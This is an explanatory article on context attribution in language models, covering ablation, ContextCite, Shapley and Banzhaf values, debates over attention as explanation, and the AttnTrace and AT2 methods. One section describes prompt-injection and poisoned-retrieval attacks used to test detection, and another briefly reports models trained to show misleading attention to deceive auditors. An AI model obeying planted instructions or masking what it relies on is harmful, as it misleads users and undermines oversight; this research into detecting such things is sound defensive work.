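# Predicting from attention which parts of its context a language model used

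## Measuring what a model used by removing parts of its context

Context attribution scores each part of a language model's input by how much it influenced a given part of the output. Language models often answer questions from material that a user or search engine supplies (the context), and the answer alone does not show whether the model used that material, misread it, or relied on its training instead. Attribution scores help people check such answers, cut a long context down to the parts that matter, and find instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page.

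The direct way to score a part of the context is to remove it and measure how the probability of the answer changes. This takes many runs of the model for every answer. Newer methods such as AT2 (Attribution with Attention) avoid most of these runs by training a small predictor that uses the model's attention weights, which the model computes anyway. But these predictors are trained on the results of removal and judged against them, so it still matters what removal measures.

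*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, is given a report of an American football game and asked for the length of the kicker Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. The model answers that it was 21 yards, and adds in a second sentence that he made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One sentence of the report mentions the 27-yard kick and another mentions the other two.

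Say that the model's second sentence is the thing to explain. It is then the *attribution target*. Each sentence of the report is a *source*; with other choices of grain, a source could be a word, a paragraph, a whole document or a region of an image. An *ablation* removes one or more sources and measures the target's probability again. The *ablation effect* of a source s is the resulting drop in log-probability:

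Δ(s) = log p(Y | X) − log p(Y | X without s)

Here Y is the target and X is everything before it (the report, the question and the response so far). Suppose the target has probability 0.5 given the full report and 0.005 without the sentence about the 21- and 25-yard kicks. The effect of that sentence is then log 100, or about 4.6. A negative effect means the source made the target less likely.

A removal test can score the existing answer instead of having the model write a new one. A language model gives a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the log-probability of a sentence is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. One *forward pass*, a single run of the model over the fixed text, computes all of them. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to keep the computation for its removal tests manageable.

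However, holding the response fixed can make the measured effect too small. In the football example, the number 21 already appears in the model's first sentence, so the model could copy it from there even after it is removed from the report. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer case, the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, so removing the birth date from the context may not change the second sentence's probability, even though the information came from the context.

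### Influence and support

Removing part of the context measures whether it influenced the model's answer, which is different from whether it supports that answer. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of attribution along these lines. A *corroborative* attribution names a source that backs the claim, as a footnote does. If a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, any reliable astronomy page corroborates the answer, whichever model gave it. A *contributive* attribution names a source that made this particular model produce the claim, and testing it means finding out what the model would have produced without that source. The paper restricts contributive attribution to training data. ContextCite applies the idea to the context, where the test takes far less computation because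 it doesn't require retraining the model.

A sentence can influence a statement without supporting it, as when a model misreads the sentence and states something false. A sentence can also fully support an answer but have no measurable influence, because the model had the fact from pre-training. One of the randomly chosen examples in *ContextCite* may be a case of this. Asked which party the Australian politician Robert Askin represented, Llama-3-8B (a model from Meta) correctly names the Liberal Party, but the highest-scored sentence in the article gets only 0.039, compared with a top score of 34.3 for a summary of a news story. The low score isn't enough to establish that the model relied on pre-training, because the score would also be low if a long article mentioned the party so many times that no single mention mattered much.

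A passage can also be on topic without the model using it. Liu and colleagues tested several measures on pools that mixed useful passages with useless ones. When the useless passages came from unrelated questions, keyword matching and embedding similarity scored nearly perfectly. When they came from the same question but contained no answer, both measures fell to chance, while the accuracy of removal tests fell by about 0.01 on the same scale.

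### Deleting text and masking attention

One of the two common ways to remove a source is to delete its text and join up what remains, as ContextCite does. This is simple and works with any model, but it can change the meaning of the sentences that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John instead.

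The alternative works inside the model, and needs a short account of attention. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, passes text through L layers, each with H *attention heads* working in parallel. At each position a head computes a raw score for every position up to that one. The softmax function then turns the raw scores r₁, r₂, … into *attention weights*:

aᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

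The weights are never negative and sum to one. They set the proportions in which the head mixes information from those positions. Each head has its own weights. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, which produces 1,152 sets of weights for each token it writes. To get one number per head and source, AT2 adds up the weights on the source's tokens and averages the sum over the target's tokens.

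Attention masking sets the raw attention scores for a source's tokens to minus infinity in every layer and head. Since exp(−∞) is zero, those tokens get no weight, and all of it goes to the remaining tokens. Both AT2 and the image method of Kang and colleagues remove sources this way. Unlike deletion, masking lets the remaining tokens keep their original positions. It does not solve the problem with Charlie, however, because the model now reads "he" with access only to John's name. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) reduce a source's influence by degrees, and they note that the field has no agreed way of doing so. Different ablation procedures can give different results for the same source.

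### The per-example surrogate

Removing sources one at a time misses their joint effects, and testing every combination is impractical because even ten sources have 1,024 subsets. ContextCite instead tests a sample of the combinations and fits a *linear surrogate* to the results. This simple model predicts the outcome of an ablation by adding up the scores of the sources that remain. For a context with d sources, the method works as follows.

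1. Draw n random vectors v of ones and zeros, with one entry per source. Each entry is 1 (keep) or 0 (remove) with probability 1/2, independently of the rest.
2. For each vector, build the reduced context, run the model over it and record f(v), the probability of the target.
3. Take the logit, g(v) = log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ).
4. Fit b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d to the recorded logits with LASSO, a form of linear regression that minimises the squared error plus a penalty λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).
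5. Read each coefficient wᵢ as the score of source i.

The surrogate predicts the logit instead of the probability because a linear formula can give values outside the range 0 to 1. For a long target, whose total probability is usually tiny, the logit is almost the same as the log-probability, so the scores stay close to the scale of Δ above. Asked which artist had worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, Llama-3-8B named Steven Wilson and his album *Grace for Drowning*. The four highest-scoring sentences, with scores from 1.46 to 1.82, together cover the album, its release date and the work with King Crimson. Under the surrogate, a score of 1.82 means that keeping the sentence multiplies the odds of the target by about six.

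The LASSO penalty pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, which assumes that only a few sources matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this assumption on news summaries and on questions about Wikipedia articles. Even in long contexts, there were usually only a few sources whose removal changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more. This sparsity lets the method work with fewer ablations than there are sources. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and the fit used 32 ablations. Ordinary regression would have 99 unknowns and 32 equations, and so no unique solution. The LASSO fit worked well because two sentences had nearly all the influence, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one. In theory, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to k log d, where k is the number of sources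 that matter and d is the total number of sources, so a longer context requires few extra ablations as long as k stays small.

Still, each vector requires a forward pass. *ContextCite* tests its method with 32, 64, 128 and 256 vectors per answer. With 32, the method already matched or beat the alternatives, including single removals, and its scores improved with more. Several statements in one response can share the same runs, but a new response needs a new set because the coefficients apply only to the sentences of one context. This is why the method's fitted model is called a *per-example surrogate*, and why there is interest in predictors that only need to be trained once.

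### Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values

When sources interact, "the effect of removing a source" can mean at least three different quantities, all familiar from game theory and from work on the value of training data. Here U(S) is the outcome when only the sources in the set S remain, and N is the full set of sources.

The *leave-one-out* value of source i is U(N) − U(N without i), which compares the full context with the context minus that source. Computing it for every source takes one pass per source plus the original run. For the Wikipedia articles in one of ContextCite's test sets, that means 166 passes on average and 872 at most.

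The *Shapley value* of source i measures how much adding it changes the outcome, averaged over all possible orders of adding the sources one at a time to an empty context. It is the only rule that meets four conditions, including symmetry (interchangeable sources get equal values) and efficiency (the values add up to the whole outcome) (Wang and Jia, 2022, *Data Banzhaf*).

The *Banzhaf value* averages the same kind of change, but gives every subset of the other sources equal weight:

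β(i) = (1 / 2^(d−1)) × Σ [ U(S with i) − U(S) ], summed over all S that lack i

Equivalently, the Banzhaf value of source i is the mean outcome over all contexts that keep it minus the mean over all contexts that drop it. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, recount a theorem of Hammer and Holzman that if a linear function is fitted by least squares to the outcomes of all subsets, weighted equally, its coefficients are the Banzhaf values. Keeping each source with probability 1/2 makes all subsets equally likely. The coefficients of ContextCite's per-example surrogate therefore estimate the Banzhaf values of the logit, subject to sampling error and the penalty's shrinkage towards zero. Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions*, observe that the theorem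 also holds for approximations that use only chosen variables, so leaving some sources out of the fit does not in itself bias the other coefficients.

Suppose that three sources state the same fact and any one of them is enough for the model to give the answer. Let U be 1 if at least one source remains and 0 if none does. Removing one source from the full context doesn't change U, so every leave-one-out value is 0. The Shapley values must be equal and sum to 1, so each is 1/3. For any one source, the other two can be present or absent in four ways, and the source makes a difference only when both are absent, so each Banzhaf value is 1/4.

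| Case | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three sources suffices | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| All three sources are necessary | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Any one of ten sources suffices | 0 | 1/10 | 1/512 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values in the second row are the same whether any one of the three sources is enough or all three are needed, so they don't show whether two sources can be safely deleted or none can. Leave-one-out distinguishes these cases, but it gives three sources that are each sufficient the same score, zero, as three irrelevant ones.

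The third row shows how the surrogate changes as the number of copies grows. With ten copies, one random context in 1,024 lacks all of them. A run of 32 ablations will miss that case about 97 per cent of the time, and the fit then has no data showing that the fact mattered. Cohen-Wang and colleagues name repeated information as a case where their linear assumption is likely to fail, and suggest holding out a few ablations to test each fit. Liaw and colleagues say that surrogates in general can fail when pieces of context interact, and they estimate leave-one-out values instead.

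The three quantities are connected by the probability p that each source stays in the context. In the three-source case, the best linear coefficient is (1 − p)², by the formula of Marichal and Mathonet. This is 1/4 at p = 1/2 and falls to the leave-one-out value of 0 as p approaches 1. Its average over all p from 0 to 1 is 1/3, the Shapley value. Choosing between the three therefore largely means choosing whether to focus on nearly complete contexts, half-empty ones, or all densities equally. Leave-one-out suits someone who wants to know whether an answer would survive the loss of a particular passage. Half-empty contexts are a less natural choice, since in practice models aren't given documents with half the sentences missing.

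Banzhaf values are efficient to estimate because each random ablation informs the estimate for every source, whereas removing one source informs only that source's estimate. *ContextCite* found that its equal weighting of ablations identified more influential sources than Kernel SHAP, a regression whose weights are chosen to yield Shapley values, especially when there were few ablations. Wang and Jia also argue that rankings by Banzhaf values withstand noise better than rankings by Shapley values or leave-one-out scores. That argument carries less weight here because it concerns the randomness of retraining a model, and a forward pass over fixed text has little of that randomness.

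### Top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

Two measures are standard for comparing attribution methods, and both go back to ablation. The *top-k drop* removes the k sources that a method τ scores highest, all together, and records the fall in the target's log-probability:

Top-k-drop(τ) = log p(Y | X) − log p(Y | X without the k top-scored sources)

A larger drop means the method found sources that matter more. For k = 1, no method can beat leave-one-out, which by definition picks the source whose removal causes the largest drop.

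The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) looks at all the scores. It draws m random ablation vectors, adds up for each one the scores of the sources that stay, and asks whether these sums put the ablations in the same order as the measured probabilities:

LDS(τ) = ρ( {f(v₁), …, f(vₘ)}, {τ·v₁, …, τ·vₘ} )

Here τ·v is the sum of the scores of the kept sources, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. Multiplying every score by ten does not change the LDS, so a high LDS does not show whether the estimated effect sizes are correct.

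In the three-source case, the top-k drop is zero for k = 1 and k = 2 and equals the whole effect at k = 3. Equal positive scores on the three sources give an LDS of about 0.61 over the eight possible contexts, whether each score is 1/3 or 1/4. Leave-one-out scores are all zero, so they give no ranking to correlate. The test ablations for the LDS are usually sampled in the same way as the surrogate's training ablations, by keeping each source with probability 1/2. This favours methods that aim to estimate Banzhaf values. ContextCite's advantage over Kernel SHAP does not depend on this sampling, because the comparison used top-k drops.

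Random scores can also have an LDS well above zero. Kang and colleagues tested them as a baseline on four vision-language models and found an average LDS of 0.29 to 0.31. This is probably because uniform random scores are all positive, so their sum rises with the number of image regions kept, and the probability of the answer generally rises too. An LDS of 0.4 in that setting is therefore a modest improvement over random scores.

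## Whether raw attention shows what a model used

An attribution method that read its scores straight off the attention weights would need no ablations. The simplest such method is *average attention*. If Aₗₕ(s) is the number that head h in layer l gives to source s, computed as in AT2, average attention is the mean over all L layers and H heads per layer:

average attention(s) = (1 / (L × H)) × Σ Aₗₕ(s), summed over every l and h

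Researchers used pictures of attention weights to explain models for some years before they checked whether the pictures were accurate. The checks began in 2019, on models much simpler than today's, and started a debate that still influences opinion. For example, Liu and colleagues cite earlier work for the view that attention scores are "fundamentally unreliable proxies for evidence use".

### The case against attention as explanation

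Jain and Wallace started the debate with *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They tested simple recurrent networks with an attention layer, according to *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023). A recurrent network reads a text word by word and produces a vector for each word, which also contains some information about the surrounding words. The attention layer gives each vector a weight and adds the weighted vectors into one, which the network uses to make its prediction.

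*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out the two premises of their argument. One is that attention weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients. (A word's gradient measures how fast the output changes when the word's vector changes slightly.) Jain and Wallace found that the agreement was often weak.

The other premise is that changing the attention weights should change the prediction. Take the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", which Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) use as an example in their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. Suppose a classifier puts most of its weight on "brilliant" and classifies the review as positive. Jain and Wallace looked for very different weights, perhaps concentrated on "finch", that would leave the output almost the same. They often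 found some, and concluded that the original weights could not be the explanation.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith ran a test closer to ablation, setting the highest attention weights in a trained classifier to zero until its decision flipped. If attention measured importance well, zeroing a few weights should have been enough, but they often had to zero many. They concluded that attention weights are "only noisy predictors" of importance, a milder verdict than some later reviews suggest, since it leaves attention with some predictive value. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that ranking words by attention multiplied by its gradient predicted their importance better than attention alone.

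Their test also differs from hiding a source from a language model. They erased vectors inside the network, and in a recurrent network the vector for "and" may already hold some information from "brilliant". A decision that survives erasing the vector for "brilliant" may therefore still depend on that word. Attention masking, as AT2 uses it, hides the source's tokens in every layer and head.

Pruthi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, changed the training procedure so that the trained model produced misleading attention weights, which could deceive someone auditing it. This matters a good deal if the developer has a reason to hide what the model relies on. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, which nobody has trained to mislead in this way.

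### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. In the trained model, one set of parameters produces the weights for every text. Jain and Wallace's search for altered weights could set each weight to any value, independently of those parameters, so it may have found weights that no version of the model would produce. Pruthi and colleagues add that nobody would rely on such weights as an explanation, because the model never displays them.

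Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention offers *an* explanation of a prediction, which a second explanation does not refute. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) adopts this position for a model that predicts which statutes apply to a legal case, and checks the explanations by deleting the sentences with the highest attention. The position is easy to defend when the input is redundant. If three passages each suffice for the answer, the model can produce the same output with its attention concentrated on either the first or the second, and in both cases the attention points to a passage that could have produced that output.

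Wiegreffe and Pinter propose another way to judge attention besides its correlation with gradients. They supply attention weights to a much simpler network, which has to use them. If the weights hold real information about which words matter, the network should perform better. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the altered weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. So the two sets may give the same output in the original model even if one is a better guide to the text.

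The reply seriously weakens the argument from altered weights, but it weakens Serrano and Smith's result less. They too changed weights by hand, but they were asking what happens when part of the input to the attention layer is removed, which requires an intervention to answer. Later work suggested that whether attention shows what a model used depends on the task. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* describes a study in which attention agreed with other importance measures and with human judgement when the model read two texts together, but was unfaithful when it read only one.

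Most of these experiments used small classifiers built before 2020, often with a single attention layer that produced one set of weights per text. A current language model has a thousand or more attention heads, and it writes sentences instead of choosing a label. The old results are a reason to test attention in current models, but they don't establish what the test will show.

### Averaged attention in current language models

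Researchers can measure whether average attention predicts ablation effects. The broader question of whether attention "explains" a model depends partly on what one wants from an explanation.

In 2024, *ContextCite* compared attention-based methods with a per-example surrogate. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues' paper on AT2, average attention was the best of the attention-based methods, and it came close to the surrogate for some models but was very inaccurate for others. Their own tests also found that its accuracy varied by model. They took 400 examples from each of four datasets, one of news summaries and three of question answering, and scored each method by its LDS and top-5 drop. Average attention scored lower than AT2 on both Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and it did quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini.

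In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B summarised an article about a betting firm, and average attention and AT2 highlighted largely the same passages. In another, Phi-3.5-mini summarised an article about a religious-freedom law in Indiana. AT2 and a surrogate fitted to 256 ablations both highlighted the White House's reaction and the states that had barred official travel to Indiana. Average attention highlighted neither and picked out fragments such as "around the clock". In the football example, with single tokens as sources, average attention gave its highest score to a token with no apparent connection to the field goals.

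Average attention works for some models and fails for others, so a good result on one model is little evidence that it will work on another. Testing it on a new model means running ablations on that model and comparing the results with the attention scores. These ablations also provide the kind of data AT2 uses to learn its coefficients.

Average attention can also stay almost the same while the model's behaviour changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies what happens when a model is told not to use a certain word. In the group of cases with most of the failures, the mention of the forbidden word in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention when the model used the word anyway, and 0.012 when it didn't. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. These are averages over heads and layers, so differences in individual heads could have cancelled out. The experiment removed nothing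 from the prompt, so it doesn't show how much the instruction influenced the output.

### Why the average goes wrong

One cause is that a head's attention weights must sum to one. Even when nothing in the context is useful to a head, its weight has to go somewhere, and much of it often goes to the first token. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*. *AttnComp* (Luo, Cao and Luo, 2025) measured the effect by giving a model questions along with the top 20 search results, results 41 to 60, results 81 to 100, or 20 random documents. The less relevant the documents were, the more attention went to the first token.

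If the first token belongs to a source, that source gets a high score for reasons unrelated to its content. A sink outside the sources also distorts the average, because a head with 95 per cent of its weight on the first token has only 5 per cent left for everything else. Heads that use the sink less therefore dominate the average, whether or not they are informative. Sinks don't absorb all the spare weight, either. Luo and colleagues found that some retrieved documents received high attention even when all of them were irrelevant.

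Heads also serve different functions, many of which have little to do with where a fact came from. *Attention, please!* (2021), a survey, lists studies in which attention followed syntax or linked a pronoun to the noun it refers to. A head that always attended to the preceding token would be tracking position, and its weights would be the same whatever that token meant. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' football example, head 4 in layer 19 of Phi-3.5-mini gives high weights to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the sentence under study. Head 22 in layer 6 and head 10 in layer 25 give high weights to seemingly unrelated parts of the report, but the average counts all three heads equally.

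A further problem is that the weight is only half of what a head does with a token. The head computes a *value vector* vᵢ for each token i and outputs the weighted sum

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

so the amount that token i contributes depends on the size of vᵢ as well as on the weight aᵢ. Suppose one token has weight 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1, and another has weight 0.2 and a vector of length 2. Their contributions have lengths 0.08 and 0.4. The second token contributes five times as much, although attention ranks it far behind. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions this among the known problems with raw weights and credits Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) with a method that takes the size of the vectors into account.

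Finally, each layer mixes information from earlier positions into the vector at a token's position, so in later layers a head that attends to a full stop may be retrieving a summary of the sentence before it. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) observed in *AttnTrace* that attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, such as full stops, and they suspect that the model uses these tokens to collect the sentence's information. If they are right, a map of single tokens will attribute the sentence's influence to its punctuation, though a score for the whole sentence could still be correct.

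### AttnTrace, a rule with no learned coefficients

These faults do not rule out a good score built from plain attention. AttnTrace is designed to find text that an attacker has planted in a model's context. It averages over all heads equally, as the baseline does, and is not trained on ablations, but it changes the baseline in two ways.

The method scores each passage by its five highest-attention tokens rather than all of them because, as the observation about full stops suggests, averaging over a hundred ordinary words would obscure the few informative weights. It also runs the model on 30 random subsets of the context, each containing 40 per cent of the passages, and averages each passage's scores across runs.

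The subsets deal with what Wang and colleagues call *dispersion*. If several passages each push the model towards the same output, they compete for the same weight. A head's raw score for a token is the dot product of two vectors, a query q from the position doing the reading and a key from the token, divided by √d, where d is the length of the vectors. Wang and colleagues prove that among m competing tokens the largest weight αₘₐₓ satisfies

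αₘₐₓ ≤ 1 / (1 + (m − 1) × exp(−‖q‖ × √(2mλ / d)))

Here λ, the largest eigenvalue of the m keys' covariance matrix, measures how widely the keys spread. If the keys are identical, λ is zero and the bound is 1/m, so each of ten copies can get at most a tenth of the weight. The bound loosens as the keys spread out. Measurements by Wang and colleagues fit the theory. When they replaced more of the other passages with planted ones at a fixed context length, the largest weight on a planted token fell steadily. With five planted passages, a random subset contains two on average, so each can get a larger share.

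They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with two kinds of attack. In one, they picked five random places in a long document and inserted at each an instruction to give a wrong answer. In the other, they used an existing attack to generate five false passages per question for the database the model searched. Each method then flagged five passages as suspect. The table gives the *precision*, which is the share of flagged passages that were planted.

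| Dataset and attack | Average attention | AttnTrace | AT2 | Leave-one-out | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, instructions | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| NarrativeQA, instructions | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| QMSum, instructions | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Natural Questions, false passages | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| HotpotQA, false passages | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
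| MS MARCO, false passages | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Even the plain average named mostly planted passages, and at least 89 per cent of the passages AttnTrace named were planted. In the instruction tests, AttnTrace found 78 to 85 per cent of the planted passages and the plain average found 63 or 64 per cent. Both missed some partly because an instruction could run across two passages, which left more than five to find, while each method named only five.

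The leave-one-out column shows how much this task differs from predicting ablation effects. The planted passages can substitute for one another, so a method that perfectly reproduced leave-one-out effects would do badly on this task. Dispersion is likewise a fault only for some purposes, since the Shapley value is designed to divide credit in a similar way.

Wang and colleagues ran one check that resembles a top-k drop. With three copies of the attacker's instruction in each MuSiQue document, the attack succeeded in 77 per cent of cases. When they removed the five passages that AttnTrace scored highest, the success rate fell to 1 per cent. So AttnTrace finds passages that the model was using, at least when an attacker has written them to dominate the answer. Ordinary documents seldom contain passages with such a strong influence, and influence in them may be harder to trace.

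Under their first premise, Jain and Wallace counted attention's weak agreement with gradients as evidence against it. But the gradient column shows that gradients do far worse than attention on this task. The models, the task and perhaps the exact gradient score differ from theirs, so this doesn't overturn their finding. It does mean that disagreement between the two measures isn't enough to show which is wrong.

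AT2 does better than the plain average on the planted instructions but worse on the false passages. Of the two reasons Wang and colleagues suggest, the more plausible is that the important heads differ between tasks. The other, dispersion, also affects the plain average, so it can't explain why AT2 does worse. Passage length may also contribute. The published AT2 adds up the weights on a source's tokens, which favours long passages, while the plain average in this comparison divides by the number of tokens. This difference would not matter in the instruction tests, where every passage had 100 words.

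AttnTrace also loses some of attention's speed advantage, because it runs the model once on each of its 30 subsets for every answer. In these tests it took eight to thirteen times as long as the plain average, but it was still much faster than ContextCite, which took minutes per answer.

### Whether choosing heads helps

Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Long-Context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective*, report a result that seems to count against the idea that the average fails because it includes uninformative heads. If that were the reason, keeping only the informative heads should improve it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B small puzzles in which Mary goes to the office, picks up an apple, goes to the bathroom and drops the apple, and the model must say where the apple was before the bathroom. They scattered these facts and similar but misleading ones through up to 64,000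 tokens of irrelevant text. Then they compared the average over all heads with the average over the 30 heads that retrieved the most relevant information.

Using only the selected heads gave nearly the same result as using all of them. When the model answered correctly, the supporting facts received a share of 0.21 with the selected heads and 0.20 with all heads, while irrelevant text received 0.72 and 0.71. Tang and colleagues therefore kept all the heads. They note that earlier studies had found specialised "retrieval heads" mainly on tasks where the model copies text, whereas their own puzzles require reasoning.

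Tang and colleagues do not state in their table whether the numbers they compare come from attention alone or from the score they go on to use, which multiplies each attention weight by the size of its gradient. The large share for irrelevant text suggests attention alone, because elsewhere in the paper the combined score gives irrelevant text much less than attention does. In either case, they chose the heads by a fixed rule, weighted the chosen ones equally and did not compare the results with the effects of ablation. The result is evidence against one simple way of selecting heads, but it does not test coefficients fitted to ablation effects.

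The same numbers are also some evidence that attention is informative. Over all heads, when the model was right, supporting facts received 0.20 of the attention and misleading facts 0.09. When it was wrong, supporting facts received 0.13 and misleading facts 0.15. Attention shifted towards the facts that would lead to the answer the model gave, although most of it went to irrelevant text in both cases.

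Multiplying attention by gradients separated the relevant text from the rest much more clearly, in line with what Serrano and Smith had found in small classifiers. But even with eight 92-gigabyte GPUs, Tang and colleagues could compute the combined score for at most 12,000 tokens, and they had to approximate it for longer texts.

### An unreliable average can hide a usable signal

The evidence supports the claim that average attention is unreliable, but not that attention carries no usable signal. An average can lose information that its parts contain. Suppose a model has two heads and a context with two sources, A and B, and only A matters for the answer. The first head gives A a weight of 0.30 and B a weight of 0.05. The second gives A 0 and B 0.60, whatever the question is. The averages are 0.15 for A and 0.325 for B, so average attention ranks the wrong source first, although the first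 head alone ranks them correctly.

Something like this appears to happen in real models. Luo and colleagues measured how much attention each head gave to sentences that people had labelled as evidence, and found heads in the middle layers that consistently favoured them. Those labels record what supports an answer, which may differ from what the model used. There is more direct evidence from Phi-3.5-mini, the model on which average attention did so badly. AT2 performed about as well there as surrogates fitted to many ablations of each answer, and at that point it uses only the attention weights that average attention also uses. The information was therefore in the weights, and averaging had hidden it. Average attention is the special case in which every head has the same coefficient, and nothing in the design of a transformer makes that the natural choice.

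## Learning one weight for each attention head

Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed AT2 to learn one coefficient for each head from ablations, so that the same coefficients can score the sources in any context. Cohen-Wang's documentation for the software, *AT2*, describes three steps: measure attention weights and the effects of removing sources in a training dataset, fit a linear formula that predicts the effects from the weights, and apply the formula to new answers.

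### From attention weights to scores

The inputs to the formula are the numbers Aₗₕ(s), one for each head and source. Written out in full,

Aₗₕ(s) = (1 / |Y|) × Σⱼ Σᵢ aₗₕ(i, j), summed over the tokens j of the target and the tokens i of the source

Here aₗₕ(i, j) is the weight that head h in layer l gives to token i when the model produces token j, and |Y| is the number of tokens in the target. For example, suppose the source and target have two tokens each, and a head gives the source's tokens weights of 0.2 and 0.1 for the first target token, and 0.4 and 0.1 for the second. The sums are 0.3 and 0.5, and their mean, 0.4, is the source's *feature* for that head.

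The score of a source is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the coefficient θₗₕ of its head:

score(s) = Σ θₗₕ × Aₗₕ(s), summed over every l and h

AT2 then predicts the outcome of an ablation by adding up the scores of the sources that remain. If v is again a vector with 1 for each source kept and 0 for each source removed,

prediction(v) = v₁ × score(s₁) + … + v_d × score(s_d)

Like ContextCite, AT2 uses a linear surrogate. ContextCite can give each source any score that fits the ablations, while AT2 has to compute every score from attention weights using the same coefficients. The attention weights all come from one run over the full context. AT2 needs ablated runs only for training, where they provide the outcomes that the surrogate should predict.

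Because the sums can be taken in either order, the prediction also equals each head's total attention to the kept sources times that head's coefficient, summed over the heads. Fitting the coefficients is therefore a regression in which each ablation is a row of data and each head is a column.

Because a feature adds up the weights on a source's tokens, the score of a sentence is the sum of the scores of its tokens. The same coefficients can therefore score words, sentences or whole documents. Dividing by |Y| matters much less, because it multiplies every source's features by the same number and so doesn't change how the sources rank for a given target.

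The number of coefficients is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so AT2 learns 1,024 coefficients for it. A model with 28 layers of 28 heads needs 784, and Kang and colleagues note that so few parameters make overfitting difficult. The number doesn't depend on the length of the context, whereas ContextCite has to fit a score for every source.

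The coefficients are specific to one model, however, because head 4 in layer 19 may serve one function in Phi-3.5-mini and a different one in Llama-3.1-8B. The developers have therefore released a separate set for each of several popular models. MadryLab's *AT2 Score Estimator for google/gemma-3-4b-it*, for example, is the set for a small Google model.

### How AT2 learns the coefficients

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained each set of coefficients on 2,000 examples from one dataset. For each example, the language model wrote a response, always choosing the most probable next token. They then measured the probability of that response under 32 random ablations, for a total of about 64,000 forward passes.

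During training, every source is a single token, and each ablation hides each token with probability 1/2, so a 20-token sentence stays intact in about one ablation in a million. AT2 therefore learns from the effects of hiding scattered tokens, even if users later want scores for whole sentences. The additive formula gives some reason to expect this to work, since it treats the effect of hiding a sentence as the sum of the effects of hiding its tokens. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the coefficients did carry over well to sentences.

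The ablations hide tokens by attention masking, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe in their appendix as setting "attention scores to zero". They presumably mean the weights after softmax, because a token with a raw score of zero would still get some weight, since exp(0) is 1.

The outcome that AT2 tries to predict is the logit of the target's probability, as in ContextCite. But where ContextCite minimises squared error, AT2 maximises the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured logits, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. For a target with predictions p₁, p₂, … and measured logits g₁, g₂, …, the loss that training minimises is the negative of that correlation:

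loss = − Σⱼ (pⱼ − p̄)(gⱼ − ḡ) / √( Σⱼ (pⱼ − p̄)² × Σⱼ (gⱼ − ḡ)² )

Here p̄ and ḡ are the means over that example's ablations. The loss is −1 if the predictions and logits lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

AT2 computes this correlation separately for each example and averages the results. A squared-error loss over all examples would instead depend heavily on differences between examples that don't help to rank the sources of a single answer. A long sentence usually has a far lower probability than a short one, whatever part of the context is missing, and ablation changes the probability of some answers much more than others. Kang and colleagues, who use the same loss for images, add that it suits a method they will judge by how well it orders ablations, which is what the LDS measures. Training on the LDS directly would be awkward because a rank correlation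 changes in jumps as the coefficients change, while the Pearson correlation changes smoothly.

The coefficients are equal at first, so training starts from average attention. It runs for 1,000 steps with Adam, a standard method that adjusts each coefficient to reduce the loss. The learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments, is 0.001 and follows a cosine schedule. Each step uses a batch of 512 examples, with one randomly chosen sentence from each response as the target. There are 2,000 examples in total, so training uses each one about 256 times.

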